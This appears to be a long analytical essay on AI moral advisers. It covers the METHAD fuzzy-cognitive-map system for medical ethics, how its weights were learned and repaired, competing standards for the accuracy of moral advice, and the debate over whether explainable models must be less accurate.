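If the weight on autonomy is −3 and everything else stays the same, the total becomes 1.90 − 2.37 = −0.47. T(−0.47) is about 0.38, so the advice is to respect her refusal. The advice changes when the weight passes about −2.4. The patient is the same in both calculations, which differ only in how much a competent refusal counts against a medical benefit. In this network, anyone can find that moral assumption by looking at one number.

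The example also shows why the calculation needs time to settle. If the effect of autonomy arrives one step later than the effect of medical benefit, the total for that step is 1.90 and the output is 0.87. When autonomy is included at the next step, the output drops to 0.38. METHAD's chart for a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment has a similar shape. It begins with a spike that reflects the very large medical benefit, and ends with a recommendation against treatment once the calculation includes her full capacity to decide.

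The real network has to be more complicated than this, because autonomy doesn't always count against treatment. If the patient wanted the transfusion, her autonomy would be a reason to give it, so METHAD needs intermediate nodes, such as the one for following the patient's preference.

### How the network learned its weights

Experts usually set the weights in a fuzzy cognitive map by hand. The Munich ethicists chose the concepts and which ones to connect, but a learning algorithm set the weight of each connection.

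The algorithm learned from medical ethics cases in published collections. For each case, the team entered the values on the form and a label, which was a number for how strongly ethicists would favour the treatment. Often the book suggested an answer. Where it didn't, the team's ethicists estimated what an ethics committee would most likely decide. The team also added copies of cases with one value changed. If a copy differs from the original only in the patient's age, for example, any difference between the two labels must be due to age.

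Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, the project's technical paper, used a genetic algorithm to set the weights. The name comes from a loose resemblance to evolution:

1. The algorithm creates a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of weights for the network.
2. It runs the training cases through the network with each set and measures how close the outputs come to the labels.
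3. It combines the best sets to produce a new generation.
4. From time to time it changes some weights at random, so that the pool doesn't become too uniform.
5. It repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

This procedure involves no moral reasoning. It keeps a set of weights because its outputs are close to the ethicists' answers, and weights that reflect poor reasons can also produce close outputs if the training cases allow it.

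### The failure on competent refusal

When the team compared METHAD's outputs with the labels on the training cases, most were close, but the outputs for one type of case were repeatedly wrong. For fully competent patients who refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses refusing blood, the output was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. If the label for such a patient were 0.1, the output would be between 0.4 and 0.7, and at the upper end of that range METHAD would advise treating her by force. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die, and the law protects her right to refuse.

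This was because many of the training cases involved a treatment that offered a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects, and these cases were labelled strongly in favour of treatment. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, adds that patients usually want such treatments. Autonomy and medical benefit therefore favoured the same decision in the vast majority of training cases, and the algorithm had very few examples from which to learn what should happen when they conflict.

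Another example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the training set has 45 ordinary cases and one refusal by a competent patient, which has a label of 0.10. The algorithm compares two sets of weights, one with autonomy at −1.5 and one with autonomy at −3, and keeps the set with the lower average error. On the refusal, the outputs are 0.67 and 0.38, as before, so the errors are 0.57 and 0.28. But suppose the average error on the ordinary cases is 0.10 for the −1.5 set and 0.11 for the −3 set. Over all 46 cases, the average errors are then about 0.110 and 0.114. The algorithm therefore keeps the −1.5 set, which overrides the patient, because her case is only one of the 46 in the average.

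If someone adds five more refusals like hers, the averages become about 0.155 and 0.130, and the algorithm keeps the other set. The team used the same logic to repair the network, adding variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor and then retraining it.

METHAD's readability helped less than one might expect. The team found the mistake by comparing outputs with labels, which works just as well on a black box, and explained it by thinking about the training cases. Readable weights could still have helped, because an ethicist who saw a weak connection from autonomy might have suspected a problem before anyone tested a refusal. But the network has 54 connections, and the effect of autonomy on the recommendation depends on several weights at once, so even a careful reader could miss the problem.

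Because the weights are readable, a person can also correct a mistake by hand, as in the change from −1.5 to −3. But the same weight affects other cases, so the change could make those results worse. Retraining on more cases adjusts all the weights together, which is safer as long as the new cases are well chosen.

### How often METHAD agrees with ethicists

The database held only 69 cases, so the team tested METHAD with three-fold cross-validation. They trained the network on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third. They did this three times with different splits, keeping the mix of case types the same. A genetic algorithm starts from random guesses and gives slightly different results each time, so they trained ten networks for each split and averaged the results.

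METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of the cases it had not seen. The second figure is the one that matters for a new patient. Agreement also varied a great deal between types of case:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
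| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Refusals, the type that had gone wrong, scored best in the end. The repair seems to have worked, at least for refusals similar to the ones the team added.

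All of these figures are very uncertain. Agreement on 75% of 69 cases means about 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 84%. For refusals, 92% means about 10 out of 11, with an interval from about 60% to nearly 100%. Mental health had only three cases in total, too few for an interval to be of much use. Each network was trained on about two of them and tested on about one, and a different answer on a single case would move the score by 33 percentage points. The 27% is a good reason not to use METHAD for psychiatric patients, but it doesn't show that the design is unsuited to them.

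The intervals are also valid only if the 69 cases are a fair sample of what happens in hospitals, but the cases come mostly from textbooks, whose editors choose them because they are instructive. The altered copies could also have made the test easier, because a test case wasn't really new if it was a near-copy of a case in the training set.

The network's size probably explains part of the drop from 92% to 75%. The network has 54 weights, but each training set held only about 46 cases, and an algorithm with more weights than cases can fit the peculiarities of its examples along with the general pattern. Meier and colleagues think METHAD would need hundreds of additional cases to become more robust.

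Agreement is also a crude measure because it depends only on whether the output and the label fall on the same side of 0.5. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the label is 0.6, but an output of 0.55 counts as right if the label is 1.0, even though the error is larger. The average distance between output and label avoids this problem. It was 0.11 for training cases and 0.23, almost a quarter of the scale, for unseen ones.

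Critics also question the cut-off, which counts a value of 0.5 or above as support for the treatment. Hildt calls it arbitrary, and Coin and Dubljević argue that the lack of a neutral midpoint creates a bias towards intervention. Under the standard rule, a node whose inputs cancel out exactly has a value of 0.5, so a balanced case would count as a recommendation to treat. Exact ties must be rare, and the larger problem is that 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "treat". Meier and colleagues partly answer this by reporting the number, which lets users see that a case is borderline and needs more thought. A hospital could go further and count anything between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 as no recommendation.

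Coin and Dubljević suspect a second source of bias, which is that METHAD in effect counts outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms, while leaving too little room for duties and people's character. It isn't clear that this favours treatment, since the questions about harm provide reasons against it and training can reduce a weight that is too large. But they have a point about what is missing, because the form has many questions about what the treatment will do to the patient and none about, for example, a promise her doctor made to her last year.

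### A number or an argument

In his 2026 paper, Lukas Meier, the lead author of the METHAD study, compares the algorithm with chatbots. One of his examples is a test of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, that Rahimzadeh and colleagues published in 2023. In the test case, a woman is in labour at 36 weeks. Her obstetrician thinks she needs a caesarean because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby, but she refuses. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles and handled beneficence and justice well.

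ChatGPT did worse on autonomy and non-maleficence. According to Meier, it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. Its answer also implied that overriding her for her own sake was ethically equivalent to overriding her to protect the baby. Many people think the baby's interests might justify overriding her, but if her own interests were enough, doctors could also force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness. ChatGPT and METHAD therefore both mishandled refusals by competent patients, despite working in completely different ways.

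The test is a poor guide to today's chatbots, which are far more capable than GPT-4, and Meier warns that a model's successors may not share its faults. A more lasting difference is that METHAD's designers could respond to a mistake by looking through their cases, seeing which kind was too rare, and adding more. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot can't inspect or change the model's training data.

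METHAD needs up to twenty input values and returns one number, such as 0.13 for strong opposition or 0.97 for strong approval. A chatbot accepts a description in ordinary language and returns an argument. It often recommends neither course of action, partly because companies restrict the ethical advice their products give. Meier considers giving a definite answer METHAD's most important advantage.

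That advantage seems smaller than he suggests, because a doctor can ask a chatbot for a number between 0 and 1. Unlike the chatbot, METHAD also lets her read the weights and node values that produced the number.

However, METHAD gives the doctor no argument. If the patient's brother asks why nobody is saving his sister, the doctor can show him a chart and a figure like 0.38, but she has to supply the reasons herself. METHAD also can't take in anything that isn't on the form. If the doctor learns that the patient converted only last month, under pressure from her brother, she could tell a chatbot in one sentence, but in METHAD she can only approximate this by lowering the grade for capacity.

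Meier's ideal tool would combine a precise judgement with a verbal justification. Byrnes and Robinson objected to pairing a chatbot with another program in a similar way, because the chatbot would have no access to the reasons for the program's recommendation. Their objection is weaker for METHAD, since a chatbot could base its explanation on the actual weights and node values, and people could check the explanation against them. Meier does not think either kind of system is ready for real decisions. He regards 75% agreement as good for a pilot but far too low for a clinic, and would limit both to teaching for now.

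### What the "autonomy" node means

Anyone inspecting METHAD can see which node represents autonomy, but they can't tell from the label what it measures. Its value comes from a few answers about age, capacity to decide, advance directives and surrogates. Hildt objects that METHAD leaves "autonomy" and "best interest" poorly defined, and that people from different backgrounds may understand them differently. A doctor might think autonomy includes freedom from family pressure, the patient might think it means living by her faith, and someone else might want to decide together with their family, but the form has no questions about any of these.

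A user could therefore agree with the recommendation because they misunderstand a high value for autonomy. The doctor might think it confirms that the patient is free from her brother's influence, when the value reflects only that she is an adult with full capacity.

Hildt also points to a published example in which the node for following the patient's best interest had a value of almost 1, while autonomy had about 0.2 and beneficence about 0.1. Most people would expect beneficence and best interest to rise and fall together, since doing good for a patient normally means serving her interests. Hildt finds it unclear how these values correspond to how people would weigh the same considerations. Part of the difficulty is that a node's influence depends on its weights as well as its value, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the principle mattered little.

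These values are a faithful explanation because they produced the output, but the explanation can still mislead people who give its words their ordinary meaning. Designers could reduce the risk by showing the answers behind each node next to its name. The doctor would learn more from "Adult, fully capable, refuses in person" than from "autonomy: 0.79", and she would notice at once that the answers leave out her patient's brother.

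## What accuracy means when the question is moral

METHAD gave the same answer as its ethicists in 75% of the cases it was not trained on. That figure measures its accuracy only if the ethicists were always right. Anyone who claims that an explainable adviser is less accurate than a black box must also say what counts as a correct answer. "Accept the refusal" could be correct because ethicists would say so, because most people would, because it follows from the doctor's own values, or because it is the right thing to do whatever anyone thinks. These standards can lead to different answers about the same patient. They also rest on different views in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

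### Agreement with experts

This standard is the easiest to apply in a hospital, and METHAD's designers used it to test their program. It assumes that some people are better at moral questions than others. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts take this assumption for granted, and that nobody has yet properly examined it in light of the debate in metaethics. A modest version of the assumption seems safe. An ethicist who has seen many refusals of treatment, knows the law and notices inconsistencies may be worth following even if there are no moral facts.

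The bigger difficulty is that experts disagree. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, MedEthEx needs one definite answer for each training case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who give conflicting answers to the same case. At best it approximates its trainer's advice, and another ethicist might disagree with that trainer about the case, the principles or the whole framework.

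Disagreement also distorts the scores. Suppose a hospital wants an adviser that gives the answer most ethicists on a panel would give, but it can afford only one ethicist to label the test cases. There are 100 cases with two options each, and this ethicist agrees with the panel's majority in 85 of them. A system that always gives the majority answer scores 85%, because its answers don't match the ethicist's labels in the other 15 cases.

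Now take a system that gives the majority answer 90% of the time, with errors that are independent of the ethicist's. It matches the label when both side with the majority. It also matches when both depart from it, since there is only one other option:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78

The system scores 78%, which looks mediocre for an adviser that agrees with the panel nine times out of ten.

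Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a case that is hard for the ethicist is often hard for the system too. The system scores 95% if all ten of its departures from the panel fall among the ethicist's 15, and 75% if none of them do. At 95%, it beats the system that never departs from the panel. A black box that outscores a readable adviser by ten points may simply have learned more of the labeller's quirks. Labels from several ethicists, with a record of how they split, would remove much of this problem, but they cost more.

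### How Delphi turned opinions into labels

Agreement with the public could matter for two reasons. Some people hold a form of relativism in which what is right in a community depends on what its members accept. Others think there are moral facts and that the judgement of many people is good evidence about them. Either way, the obvious method is to ask a large number of people.

Delphi's designers did this on a very large scale. The Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators released the system in October 2021, and today's chatbots are far more capable, but its method shows clearly what a figure for public agreement can mean. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set of 1.7 million examples drawn from earlier datasets. For the largest of these, researchers had taken everyday situations from an advice column, Reddit forums and a collection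 of short stories, and paid crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about them, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am.

The Delphi team split each rule into an input, such as "running the blender at 5am", and a label, such as "it's rude". A broader label marked the action as positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning up to the person. The team then created more examples by rephrasing actions as questions, adding context, and using software to reverse rules so that Delphi would learn to reject the false versions. The 1.7 million examples therefore contain far fewer separate human judgements, and the largest source had 292,000 rules.

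Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3 with no examples to guide it. The 92.8% is the average of 91.2% for descriptions of situations and 94.3% for statements to accept or reject. The team scored samples of Delphi's answers, counting an answer as correct if at least two of three crowdworkers found it plausible.

On a stricter test, which required matching the three-way label for a situation, Delphi scored 80.4%. The score rises to 93.5% if "positive" and "discretionary" count as the same answer. Jiang and colleagues merged them because the line between them is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, could be called either. But the distinction can matter a great deal when giving advice. A doctor may want to know whether trying again to persuade her patient would be good or merely optional.

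Some of the questions were also easy by design. One of the source datasets left out divisive topics such as mercy killing, so a high score on its cases is weak evidence of how well a system would handle the cases that reach an ethics committee.

### Why critics said Delphi described opinion

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that no amount of agreement with crowdworkers could show that Delphi's answers were right. They contrast morality with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. The ox's weight could be checked on a scale. They think morality has no single checkable answer, so averaging moral judgements is a category error.

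Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, could reject the comparison, since on their view a crowd might get close to those facts. But whether or not moral facts exist, Talat and colleagues note that majorities in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on those majorities could inherit the prejudice. Averaging cancels mistakes only when people err in different directions, so it won't remove a prejudice that most people share. The available demographic data suggest that Delphi's crowdworkers were mostly white and North American, so they probably shared many assumptions.

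Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They say they aim strictly to describe people's moral common sense, and that a system built this way needs principles of justice to correct shared biases. Talat and colleagues answer that a system can't stay descriptive while it gives verdicts on new cases, because "it's wrong" is a claim about what people should do. They have a point about the wording. "Most American crowdworkers would call this wrong" is a prediction that a survey could confirm. Delphi's output omitted whose opinion it was predicting, so a user who reads only "it's wrong" can easily mistake the prediction for moral advice.

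### What newer models match

Recent chatbots do well on this kind of test without any special moral training set. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge the same 500 short cases, with three people judging each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which newer models have since replaced, each matched the human majority in 88% to 89% of cases. The human judges agreed with one another 88% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching another individual, so these results don't quite put the models level with people, but they leave little room for improvement on cases like these.

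Machidon and colleagues also compared reasons. When people and models judged an everyday action wrong, they picked the principles it violated from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers scored each pair of judges by dividing the number of principles both picked by the number either picked, so 1 means identical choices and 0 means no overlap. Pairs of people averaged 0.42, pairs of leading models 0.69, and mixed pairs (which included some smaller models) 0.35. The models agreed with each other much more than people did, but people and models overlapped only a little less than people did among themselves, so much of the gap reflects ordinary human disagreement. People's reasons are an even less settled standard for accuracy than their answers.

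A match with the majority can also hide how divided people are. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* put similar dilemmas to chatbots, including the now outdated GPT-4o family. On a scale where 0 means no preference, people's preference for sparing humans over pets was 0.6, and for most GPT-4o models it was 0.9. The figures for sparing people who were obeying the law were 0.4 and 0.8. The models' preference on age was weaker than people's, at 0.2 against 0.5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that larger models generally track average human preferences closely but answer almost deterministically where people's answers are graded.

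Suppose 60% of the public would accept the patient's refusal and 40% would not. A system that always recommends accepting it matches the majority every time, but its users never learn that four in ten people disagree. A simple accuracy score can't reveal this problem, but comparing the system's confidence with the actual split would.

### Advice that people rate highly

Another way to evaluate a moral adviser is to have people rate its advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments published in 2025 by the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues. In one, people rated the model's moral explanations as slightly better than those of other members of the public. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the New York Times. They rated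 GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because there was no answer key and "correct" was just one of the qualities people rated. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says it is wrongheaded to assume that crowdworkers' casual verdicts are more reliable than Appiah's. A hurried reader may, for understandable reasons, reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought.

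Ratings don't reliably measure public opinion either, because the raters have already read the advice. Someone might at first think that the doctor should overrule her patient, then be persuaded by the model's case for accepting the refusal and rate the advice as correct. The advice has then helped to create the agreement that researchers count in its favour. To find out whether advice matches public opinion, researchers would have to ask people for their answers before showing them any advice.

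Good writing can also raise the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier study that compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. Another problem with Dillion's comparison is that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

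Meincke and colleagues dealt with both problems in their own pilot study by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release and giving the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. The raters included members of the public, MBA students, and a panel of 17 scholars and clergy. Their ratings of usefulness on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and Appiah. When raters had to choose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time overall. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, which is too close to half for such a small panel to show a real preference. This is good evidence that even an old model could write advice that informed readers find as useful as a professional's, although two pieces of advice can be equally useful to read and still recommend opposite things.

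### Consistency with the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed adviser would aim to match the user's own principles. This standard requires the fewest metaethical assumptions, because advice that is conditional on the user's principles can be correct even if there is no moral truth. It does require users to have values stable enough to match. To measure accuracy, researchers could ask a user to judge a set of cases, build a model from some of the judgments, and check how often it predicts the rest.

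Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, looked at whether people's judgements are stable and simple enough for this. They interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant said which facts about patients should matter, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained each choice. The profiles listed years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

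Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

Many previous studies assume a linear model, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the points. Half of the participants reasoned in ways that such a model can't represent. If each dependent has a fixed weight, a second child adds as much as the first, but one participant cared only whether a patient had any dependents, because losing a parent seemed terrible whether one child suffered or two. Another gave more weight to the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar, so the weight of one fact depended on the others.

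Keswani and colleagues conclude that the readable models in common use don't fit how people decide, while neural networks might predict the answers better but would be hard to interpret. The study didn't build either kind of model, so it can't show how large the difference in accuracy would be. Its evidence is also stronger against linear models than against readable models in general, because participants explained many of their thresholds and exceptions in a sentence or two. A readable set of rules could include "count dependents only as some or none", and Keswani and colleagues themselves suggest combining rules with points.

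The interviews may also exaggerate how unstable people's values are, because two of the three comparisons came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers on a second viewing. Most everyday moral questions are probably easier. But people who change their minds while giving reasons may be getting closer to what they really value, in which case a system that matched their first answers would be accurate about those answers rather than their values. If the standard is a user's *considered* values, the test should use the answers they give after reflection, ideally on more than one occasion.

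### Moral truth

The most demanding standard is that the advice should be right, whatever experts, the public or the user think. This requires moral realism, or at least some sense in which everyone could be mistaken. Many people rely on something like this standard when they say that slavery was wrong even when most people accepted it. There is no agreed way to measure whether advice meets the standard.

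One option is to measure accuracy against a moral theory. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, point out that a utilitarian model can be right or wrong by utilitarian standards, whatever people think. But someone still has to choose the theory, and philosophers are split almost evenly. In the survey the paper cites, 32% favoured consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), 31% deontology, which centres on duties, and 37% virtue ethics, which centres on character.

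Takeshita and colleagues therefore combine all three, using a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each theory scores the options. The method divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that no theory dominates just by using bigger numbers, then multiplies them by how much confidence the theory deserves and adds up the results:

total score of an option = Σ (confidence in theory) × (theory's standardised score for that option)

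Suppose a utilitarian model gives "try again" 10 points and "accept" 0, because a life is at stake, while the other two models each give "accept" 1 point and "try again" 0. The standard deviations are 5, 0.5 and 0.5, so dividing by them gives each theory's preferred option 2 points and the other 0. With equal confidence in the three theories, "accept" wins by two theories to one. With 60% confidence in utilitarianism and 20% in each of the others, "try again" wins by 1.2 to 0.8.

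When there are only two options, standardising them in this way erases how strongly each theory prefers one. The method then becomes a weighted vote, decided entirely by how much confidence each theory is given. A wider reference set of actions would avoid this, but Takeshita and colleagues found such a set too hard to choose. The method was an attempt to get beyond opinion, but its equal weights rest on the survey of philosophers, its training labels came from crowdworkers, and part of its evaluation used the judgements of three philosophy PhD students.

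### Where a trade-off is possible

Explainability trades off against accuracy only if a black box gives more correct answers than any readable system could, and people can find that out. This is most likely when accuracy means agreement with public opinion, because labels are plentiful and opinion depends on small details that a short list of rules would miss. Delphi, for example, classified killing a bear as acceptable if done to save a child but not to please one. But the extra accuracy would only give a hospital a better forecast of opinion, and a doctor who wants to know what she should do has little reason to give up an explanation for that.

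Systems can also differ in how often they agree with experts, but a difference means little unless it is larger than the uncertainty in the labels. With a few dozen cases and one ethicist's answers, a difference of five or ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

If advice is judged by the user's own values, a black box might predict some users' choices better than an interpretable model. But for users, working out what they value involves examining reasons and sometimes rejecting them. A system that predicts their answers but can't show what those answers depend on gives them little to reflect on, so for this purpose explainability is part of what makes the advice good.

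If accuracy means matching the moral truth, there could in principle be a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. An opaque adviser could be right more often than an explainable one, as Howell's imaginary Google Morals is. A utilitarian might be able to measure part of the gain by checking how well each system predicts the consequences of an action. Everyone else could check the adviser only against their own moral judgement, as McGrath pointed out. Where they disagreed with it, they would need its reasons to work out which of them was wrong.

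## Whether explainable systems must be less accurate

Many researchers think that models that are easier to understand are generally less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, describes rule sets and decision trees as easier to understand and deep neural networks as more accurate. Other researchers think this trade-off seldom holds in practice. A hospital choosing an AI moral adviser needs to know who is right, because if the trade-off does hold, an adviser that is easy to understand will give some patients worse advice than a black box would.

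### Why a readable model might make more mistakes

People can follow a model only if it is fairly simple, and a simple model can express fewer patterns. For example, one participant in the kidney interviews cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. A model that gives fixed points for each dependent will get some of that participant's choices wrong, however many examples it learns from. A large neural network could represent that view, along with much stranger patterns.

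Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, explains the trade-off in terms of sets. Take all the models that a learning algorithm could choose from, and then only the readable ones. The readable models are part of the larger set, so the best of them can match the best model overall but can't beat it:

lowest error among readable models ≥ lowest error among all models

There is a trade-off between readability and accuracy only if no readable model is about as accurate as the best model.

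The inequality describes how well models fit the data that the algorithm learned from. A doctor cares about the next patient, and on new cases a readable model can win. To see why, it helps to split a model's mistakes into three parts:

share of wrong answers = noise + simplification error + estimation error

Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the information it receives. If two patients have identical answers on METHAD's form but need different advice, any model that sees only the form will give at least one of them the wrong advice. Simplification error is the extra error that even the best possible model of a given type makes because the truth is more complicated than the model. Estimation error arises when there are too few examples to find that best model. A flexible model has so many possible settings that a small set of examples can't separate the good ones from those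 that fit by luck.

Suppose noise is 5 percentage points for both a readable and a flexible model. Simplification error is 6 points for the readable model and 1 point for the flexible one. Estimation error, in points, is 200 divided by the number of examples for the readable model, and 1,200 divided by that number for the flexible one. With these invented figures, the shares of wrong answers are:

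| Labelled examples | Readable model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 30% |
| 200 | 12% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0% | 6.0% |

With 50 examples, the readable model makes half as many mistakes as the flexible one. Beyond 200, the flexible model makes fewer, because more examples reduce estimation error but not simplification error. Real models don't follow such simple formulas, and large networks often need fewer examples than their size would suggest, but the pattern is common.

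Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, connect this to a decades-old debate among statisticians and philosophers about simple models and accurate ones. They say a trade-off requires two goals that can't both be met and a hard choice between them. By that definition, a hospital with 50 examples faces no trade-off in this illustration, since the readable model is also the more accurate one.

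### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex London made a well-known case in 2019 for putting accuracy before explainability in medicine. He pointed out that doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

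London concluded that hospitals should test a system on a specific task and then use it for that task, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs. If a black box is right about 95% of patients and a readable model about 90%, choosing the readable model means 50 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless good evidence shows that their benefits make up for the mistakes. Members of the public may partly agree. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, cites a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

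London also defended a neural network that critics often cite as a warning. The network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This seemingly absurd rating arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network was right about what happens under standard care, and that the mistake would be using its prediction to decide who needs care. This is a fair reply, but somebody still has to notice what a system is predicting, and that is easier with a model people can read.

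His argument depends on people being able to test a system's results without understanding how it reached them. Moral advice has no such independent test, so his argument is much stronger for a program that reads scans than for one that advises on whether to respect a patient's wishes.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the choice London describes seldom arises. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She points out that a widely copied chart of the trade-off, from a US defence research agency, has no units on its axes and doesn't come from any data. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, diagnosis and previous treatment. She says simple models often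 do about as well as complex ones on properly prepared data of this kind.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She compares it with a three-rule model that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

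This comparison is weak evidence that simple models can match complex learned ones because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complex to understand. The comparison therefore shows only that the secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate than a simple model. For evidence about learned models, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, in which readable models and standard machine learning tools were about equally accurate.

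The length of the COMPAS form also makes data-entry mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 18% for a form with 20 entries, like METHAD's. A complex system can therefore be less accurate in daily use than it was in testing.

Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy over time. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

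Rudin expects accurate, readable models to be common because many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains at least one that people can read. Rudin presents this as a conjecture. For a clinical ethics dataset of only 69 cases, a readable model that fits well probably exists, but so do many others that fit equally well and would give the next patient different advice.

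Finding a good readable model can take a lot of computing. One method that Rudin describes looks for the model with the lowest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

The size of a rule list is the number of rules in it. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

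Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box. She suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task. This rule would suit AI moral advisers because it would force sellers to run the comparison.

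### A test on schools and houses

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both sides of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and records of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, to predict which would sell for at least $645,000. For each dataset, they trained three types of black-box model, four types of readable model, and a baseline that ignored the details of each case.

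They measured accuracy over all cases and among the 25% that each model ranked highest. The second measure matters because a school might have enough tutors for only 25% of its students, or a county might have enough assessors to inspect only 25% of its houses.

| Measure | Best black box | Best readable model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: correct overall | 89% | 88% | 77% |
| Students: correct among the top quarter | 77% | 77% | 20% |
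| Houses: correct overall | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| Houses: correct among the top quarter | 85% | 78% | 20% |

Three of the four comparisons show almost no difference. In the fourth, the black box scores seven points higher. If assessors inspected a quarter of these houses, that difference would mean about 380 more correct choices. Whether there is a trade-off can therefore depend on how the system will be used.

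To measure explainability, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each person saw one black box and one readable model, predicted each model's output for a new student or house, and named the model's most important feature. People did about equally well with both kinds of model and rated the readable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true.

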